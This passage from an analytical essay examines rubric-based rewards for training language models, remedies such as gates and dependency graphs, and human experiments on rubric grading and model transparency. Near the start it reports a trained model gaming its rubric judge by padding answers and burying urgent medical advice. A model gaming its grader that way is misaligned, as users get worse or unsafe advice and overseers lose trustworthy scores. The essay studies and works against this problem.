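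Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters in response to a message that said only "My baby has a fever," and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising the user to call 911.

No clinicians rated these answers, so the fall could partly reflect the judge. However, when two judge models compared answers without any rubric, both preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Training on a weighted sum doesn't always make answers worse, though. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing, where both judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

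The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model that dropped the key advice and mentioned one more rubric item would therefore score higher.

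They then changed one part of the training at a time. Each result is an average over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
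| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped. Implicit aggregation, which assigns one overall score directly, is less transparent than the weighted sum but beat it by 10.7 points on appropriateness and 2.8 on coverage. This is the clearest measured difference between explicit and implicit aggregation.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, not the medical criteria, but their results support only part of this. Combining the same criteria differently recovered between a third and two-fifths of the lost appropriateness, but every trained version in the table remained at least 17 points below the untrained model.

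Flaws in the rules and in the judge's verdicts probably explain some of the rest. No criterion penalised burying the important advice. The trained model also seems to have learned what its judge would overlook. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half.

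### Remedies and where they put the judgement

Several remedies are meant to stop easy criteria from making up for a failed essential one. The table shows three of them applied to the bicarbonate example. Grouping puts the four criteria about the calculation in one group and the three about the dose in another. The gate gives zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion. The dependency graph makes the correct dose a strong prerequisite for the criteria about the calculation.

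| Method | Unsafe long answer | Safe short answer | Where the judgement goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55% | 49% | The weights |
| Grouped criteria | 0% | 49% | The choice of groups and the verdict on each |
| Gate | 0% | 0% | The "essential" label and the pass mark |
| Dependency graph | 25% | 49% | The links between criteria and the size of each discount |

**Grouped criteria.** If a group earns its points only when an answer meets every criterion in it, the group's verdict is the product of the separate verdicts. A model then gains little in training from meeting one easy criterion. For example, if a group has three independent criteria and the model meets each of the first two half the time, raising its success rate on the third by 10 percentage points raises its chance of passing the group by only 2.5 points.

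In the system from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and writes a description of each, ending with a failure clause that names something an answer must not do, such as delaying urgent care. A judge model then gives one verdict per group, and the system does not multiply the verdicts. This moves most of the judgement from the formula into the verdict. Allowing partial credit for a group worked about as well as requiring every criterion, and so did putting all the criteria in a single group. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the judge consider criteria together rather than from strict multiplication.

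Grouping leaves a reader with fewer verdicts to inspect. A high score in one group can also still offset a low score in another, because the group scores are added together. Answers from the model trained this way averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

**Gates for essential criteria.** *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a gate for questions about images that gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Extra detail can't make up for either failure, but somebody still has to decide which criteria are essential. In the bicarbonate example, the rubric marks the formula as essential, so the safe short answer also gets zero.

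The pass mark is another judgement, and in this system it is partly relative. The evaluator rescales scores among the answers to the same prompt before it applies the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and three answers score 0.2, 0.55 and 0.95 on an essential criterion. The middle score becomes (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.47, so that answer fails. If the worst answer had scored 0.1, the same middle answer would have passed, with a rescaled score of 0.53.

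Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. If an answer meets four essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently, the answer has a 19% chance of getting no reward. The system's code checks are meant to limit such errors. A model extracts a value without seeing the correct one, and a program then checks it. Removing the program raised the rate of undeserved credit from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the evaluator. The program therefore helps a little, but it still relies on the model's extraction.

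Models trained with the whole system averaged between 77.7 and 78.2 on 15 image benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models whose reward checked only the final answer. The systems differed in several ways, so these scores don't show whether the gate helped.

**Dependency graphs.** Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, use a softer version of the same idea. An answer should get less credit for using evidence well, for example, if its facts are wrong. A model reads each rubric and links the criteria that depend on one another. If criterion i depends on criterion j, the adjusted verdict is

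qᵢ = gᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ]

λ is the share of credit a criterion keeps when its prerequisite fails. The researchers set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 where a criterion applies only if another is met. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for use of evidence but 0.3 for accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for it. The adjusted verdict is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40.

Averaged over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6 when trained this way, 66.4 with a plain weighted sum, and 64.0 with a hard gate on the same links. The hard gate's low score suggests that strict rules are risky when verdicts are noisy. However, this gate removed credit only from dependent criteria, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a gate that removes the whole reward.

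The links carry information, because on HealthBench a graph with random links did slightly worse than no graph. They also add a new source of error. Two people checked 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but this check could not find links that the model had missed. The values of λ are priorities that people set by hand, as they did the original weights.

Rewriting the rules achieved part of the graph's gain. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the criterion that depended on it and kept the plain sum, the average across two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 using the graph. A developer who cares most about readability might prefer the rewritten rules, since each condition is stated in the criterion itself.

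Most of these scores come from rubrics, so they could rise while answers get worse in ways the rubrics miss. Blind comparisons provide some evidence against this, since people preferred the answers from graph-based training to those from plain-sum training in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. But the raters judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether experts would call them correct.

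**Weights from item response theory.** Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational testing, and the Rasch model in the essay audit belongs to it. A common version gives the chance that an answer meets criterion i as

P(met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, bᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion, and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. If the model is right and aᵢ and bᵢ are known, the sum Σ aᵢ gᵢ contains all the information in the verdicts about θ. Developers could therefore use the discriminations as weights instead of choosing weights by hand.

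The judgement would then move into the sample of answers and the assumption that a single quality explains all the verdicts. A criterion gets a high weight when its verdicts tend to agree with the others, whatever the reason. If a judge favours long answers on several criteria, the verdicts on those criteria will agree more, their weights will rise, and θ will partly measure length. An essential criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq" could get a low weight if getting the dose right is only weakly correlated with meeting the other criteria. The score would still be a sum, so an answer could fail that criterion and make up the points on easier ones. The developers would also have to estimate the weights again as training changed the model's answers.

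## Experiments with people who use rubrics or read transparent models

People who grade with a rubric are opaque too, since nobody can inspect how a teacher decides that a story has "some detail". Trained essay raters also show halo effects, as AI judges do. But researchers can test directly whether written rules reduce bias by randomly varying what graders see. Similar experiments can test the other argument for explicit rules, that people oversee a system better when they can see how it works.

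### One piece of writing under two names

Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, recruited 1,549 US teachers online. Each read a short account of a weekend, written in a child's handwriting and supposedly by a boy in second grade (aged seven or eight). Quinn randomly assigned each teacher one of two versions, which differed only in the name of the boy's brother. The name was Dashawn in one, which suggested a Black author, and Connor in the other, which suggested a White author.

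Each teacher rated the writing twice. The first scale had seven levels, from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", and no stated criteria. The second was a four-level rubric that covered only how well the writer recounts an event. The table shows how many teachers chose "at grade level" or higher on the first scale, and how many chose "recounts an event with some detail" or higher on the second. The figures come from Quinn's own account in Education Next (2021), and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

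| Teachers | Scale | "Dashawn" version | "Connor" version | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Grade level | 30.6% | 35.3% | 4.7* |
| All | Rubric | 36.4% | 37.0% | 0.6 |
| Women | Grade level | 32.1% | 39.4% | 7.3* |
| Women | Rubric | 33.1% | 36.1% | 3.0 |
| White teachers | Grade level | 30.1% | 38.1% | 8.0* |
| White teachers | Rubric | 36.5% | 37.1% | 0.6 |

The results for women and for White teachers are exploratory, and the two groups overlap. Neither men nor teachers of colour showed a significant gap on either scale.

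The teachers also rated how warmly they felt towards Black and White Americans, and 675 of them completed a valid test of implicit associations between race and competence. Neither measure predicted the size of the gap. A school could not have used either one to identify the biased graders, much as a developer cannot rely on a judge model's written reasons to find out which false labels influenced it.

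### What the null result can establish

The 2020 paper reports "no evidence of racial bias" under the rubric, but this doesn't show that bias was absent. If the two groups of teachers were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error on the rubric gap is roughly 4.8 points, so the true gap could be between 4 points in favour of the "Dashawn" version and 5 points in favour of "Connor". That range includes the 4.7-point gap found on the vague scale. Narrowing the margin to half that gap would take about 6,500 teachers.

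One gap can also be significant and the other not without the two being reliably different. Here the gap fell by 4.1 points. Because the same teachers gave both ratings, the uncertainty of that fall depends on how strongly their two ratings correlate. By the same rough calculation, the fall would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.6.

All the teachers used the vague scale first, so that the rubric could not influence their first rating. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of rating the same text a second time. The scales also differed in their number of levels, which Quinn acknowledges might have affected the size of the measured bias.

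The rubric also covered a narrower set of qualities. If a teacher's expectations mainly affect judgements of vocabulary and spelling, a rubric about recounting an event would keep that bias out of the score, but the teacher would still be biased. The bias could return to the score as soon as the school added a criterion for vocabulary. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a vague scale lets bias in, but only suggestive evidence that a specific criterion reduces it.

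Repeating the false-label experiments on judge models given a full rubric could avoid some of these problems. A judge model that rates a text in a new call has no memory of its earlier rating, so researchers could compare the two scales without an order effect. But they would need many different texts, because a thousand runs of one judge on one text are not equivalent to ratings from a thousand teachers.

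The effects of training may also not transfer from teachers to judge models. These teachers received the rubric without training or worked examples. According to Education Next, earlier research suggests that rubrics make grading more reliable only if teachers learn how to use them. For a judge model, the nearest equivalent to training is a set of worked examples in the prompt, which only partly reduced the bias towards certain score options.

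### Redefining merit to fit a candidate

The teachers received a finished rubric, whereas *Constructed Criteria* (2005), by the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, studied evaluators who decide for themselves which criteria matter. Participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants rated whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job, but did not do the same for the woman. They did not rate the man's abilities above the woman's.

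In the notation used earlier, the verdicts gᵢ were the same for both applicants and the weights wᵢ changed. The bias was therefore

ΔS = Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ

Here is an invented example, with qualifications graded from 0 to 10.

| Applicant | Street experience | Education | Weight on street experience | Weight on education | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streetwise man | 9 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| Streetwise woman | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
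| Educated man | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.2 |
| Educated woman | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

Both men gain 1.2 points although every grade is correct. An auditor who averaged the weights would find 0.5 on each criterion for both men and women, and might conclude that the evaluator treats them alike. To find the bias, the auditor would have to check whether the evaluator gives more weight to each applicant's strengths.

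In a further experiment, Uhlmann and Cohen asked some participants to commit to the importance of each criterion before they learned the applicant's gender. The discrimination disappeared in this group, which suggests that shifting the criteria was a cause of the discrimination and not just an excuse for it. However, the samples were small, so this result is open to the same doubt as the lack of a difference among teachers who used the rubric.

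A later replication with much greater statistical power did not find the original bias. It combined materials from the first police-chief experiment and a 2007 follow-up. Male evaluators favoured the woman by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had predicted that male evaluators would favour the man. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria evaluators endorsed.

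Attitudes may have changed since 2005, or participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. Those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman. Tests of judge models may have the same problem, because the models' training text may include descriptions of these experiments.

Unsafe Science's *REVERSAL* describes a similar outcome for a study of hiring in science. The original study found bias against women, while three larger experiments with nearly identical methods found bias against men. Neither set of replications tested rubrics, but both are reasons to be wary of correcting an evaluator with a fixed bonus for whichever group an older study found at a disadvantage.

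### When the rules have to be fixed

The police-chief replication did not repeat the experiment on prior commitment, so that finding rests only on the original small sample. Better evidence comes from a preregistered experiment on a different subject by the psychologist Charles Ebersole (2019), with 1,514 adults. They read about two studies that compared home care with day care for children. One study used random assignment and the other statistical matching, and they reached opposite conclusions. Participants who saw the results straight away rated the study that agreed with their existing beliefs as the better one. This effect disappeared among participants who first had to say which method they considered more valid.

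A later analysis of the same data looked at parents and people who planned to have children who thought home care was better but used day care, or expected to. Their ratings followed what they believed rather than what they presumably hoped to hear. It is unclear whether a judge model wants anything, but it certainly has learned expectations. If expectations are enough to shift a person's criteria, they might also shift a model's.

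The criteria and weights should therefore be final before the evaluator learns anything about the candidate that might influence them. Human evaluators have to keep to what they said, but a program can enforce this for a judge model. If a formula with fixed weights combines the verdicts, the term Σ gᵢ Δwᵢ is zero whatever the judge expects. ArmoRM's weights also meet this condition because they depend only on the prompt.

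Under implicit aggregation, by contrast, the judge reads the answer before deciding how much each criterion counts, as the participants in 2005 did. A judge model that writes its own rubric after seeing the answers can choose the criteria as well as their weights. Researchers could test for constructed criteria by giving a judge pairs of answers with opposite strengths, swapping the labels, and checking whether the stated importance of each criterion changes with the labels.

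Fixing the weights in advance prevents an evaluator from adjusting them to suit a candidate, but bias can still enter in two ways. An evaluator can interpret a vague criterion more generously for a favoured candidate, so that the same story has "some detail" from one child and too little from another. Whoever writes the rules can also choose criteria that are known to favour a group. For example, someone who expects most of the women applying to have more education than street experience can give street experience a high weight before any applications arrive.

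Committing to rules early also has a drawback when the rules are incomplete. For example, a medical rubric may have no criterion for a dangerous error that nobody foresaw. Developers can handle this by revising the rubric between rounds and rescoring every answer under the new version. Adding a criterion only for the answer that exposed the gap would recreate the problem that early commitment is meant to prevent.

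### People who can see how a model works

Rules are also supposed to help the person who reads the score. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that computed a weighted sum, much like a rule layer. In most of the experiments, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

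Some participants saw a "clear" model, with its weights, and others saw a "black box" that gave only its prediction. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The versions made the same prediction for all but one of the apartments, so they differed mainly in how the researchers presented them.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If m is the model's prediction, q the participant's guess at it, and p the participant's own estimate, the two main measures are

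simulation error = |m − q|

deviation = |m − p|

A low simulation error means the participant understands what the model will do. A low deviation is good when the model is right, but when the model is badly wrong, it means the participant failed to correct it.

People who saw the clear model with two features were the best at predicting its output. The weights were therefore a good explanation by the test proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the black box with eight features. Following it would have helped them, since the model was more accurate on average than the people who adjusted its predictions. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so a large benefit is unlikely.

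The third experiment measured the same thing in another way, by asking for an estimate before and after participants saw the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly.

To test whether people catch mistakes, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added the full amount for each bathroom and greatly overestimated the price. The table shows how seeing the model's weights affected people's corrections, in standard deviations converted approximately from the paper's test statistics. A positive number means that people who saw the weights corrected the mistake less.

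| Experiment | People compared | Effect of seeing the weights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| 2. Prices cut to a tenth | 598 | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| 3. Own estimates first | 802 | 0.01 | −0.13 to 0.15 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.56 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Transparency did modest harm in three of the four experiments. The researchers attribute this to the weights, which gave people more to read and distracted them from the strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a message that pointed out the layout removed the harm. On a second, even stranger apartment, the message reduced the effect from about 0.35 to 0.16, and the remaining difference was not significant.

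In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. This may have made them look more carefully at each apartment. When they made their final estimates, they also saw their own first estimates instead of their guesses at the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show which change helped.

The evidence that transparency made people more confident is weak. In the first experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the clear model with two features than in the black box with eight. The second experiment found no significant difference. Despite their extra confidence in the first experiment, people did not follow the clear model more closely.

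### From apartment prices to rubric scores

In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the clear model with eight features were the least accurate at predicting the model's output and made the largest errors in their own estimates. A typical HealthBench rubric has more than eight criteria, so a full score sheet is closer to this version than to the one with two features. Developers might do better to show the total first and reveal the verdicts and weights on request. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this approach for model details in general but did not test it.

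The weights helped the researchers themselves, who saw that the model valued every bathroom at $350,000 and designed apartments to expose the fault. Hisada and colleagues did something similar with HealthBench's criteria. Explicit rules may therefore help people who have time to look for faults in advance more than people who must approve one score after another.

The comparison is limited because the participants were members of the public on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, not specialists checking work in their own field. The number of bathrooms was also always correct, so the mistake came from the formula. In a rubric evaluator, the mistake may be a false verdict, which a reader can't find by studying the weights. A direct test would show people the same answers with either a total score or a full list of verdicts, include some false verdicts, and record people's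 corrections and confidence.

The two changes that went with better oversight should be easy to try with people who review an AI evaluator's scores. Reviewers could rate an answer themselves before seeing its score sheet, and the evaluator could warn them when an answer is unusual. The warning would be harder to provide than in the experiment, where the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. An evaluator would need a way to recognise unusual answers, and if another model did this, its mistakes would affect which answers reviewers examined closely.
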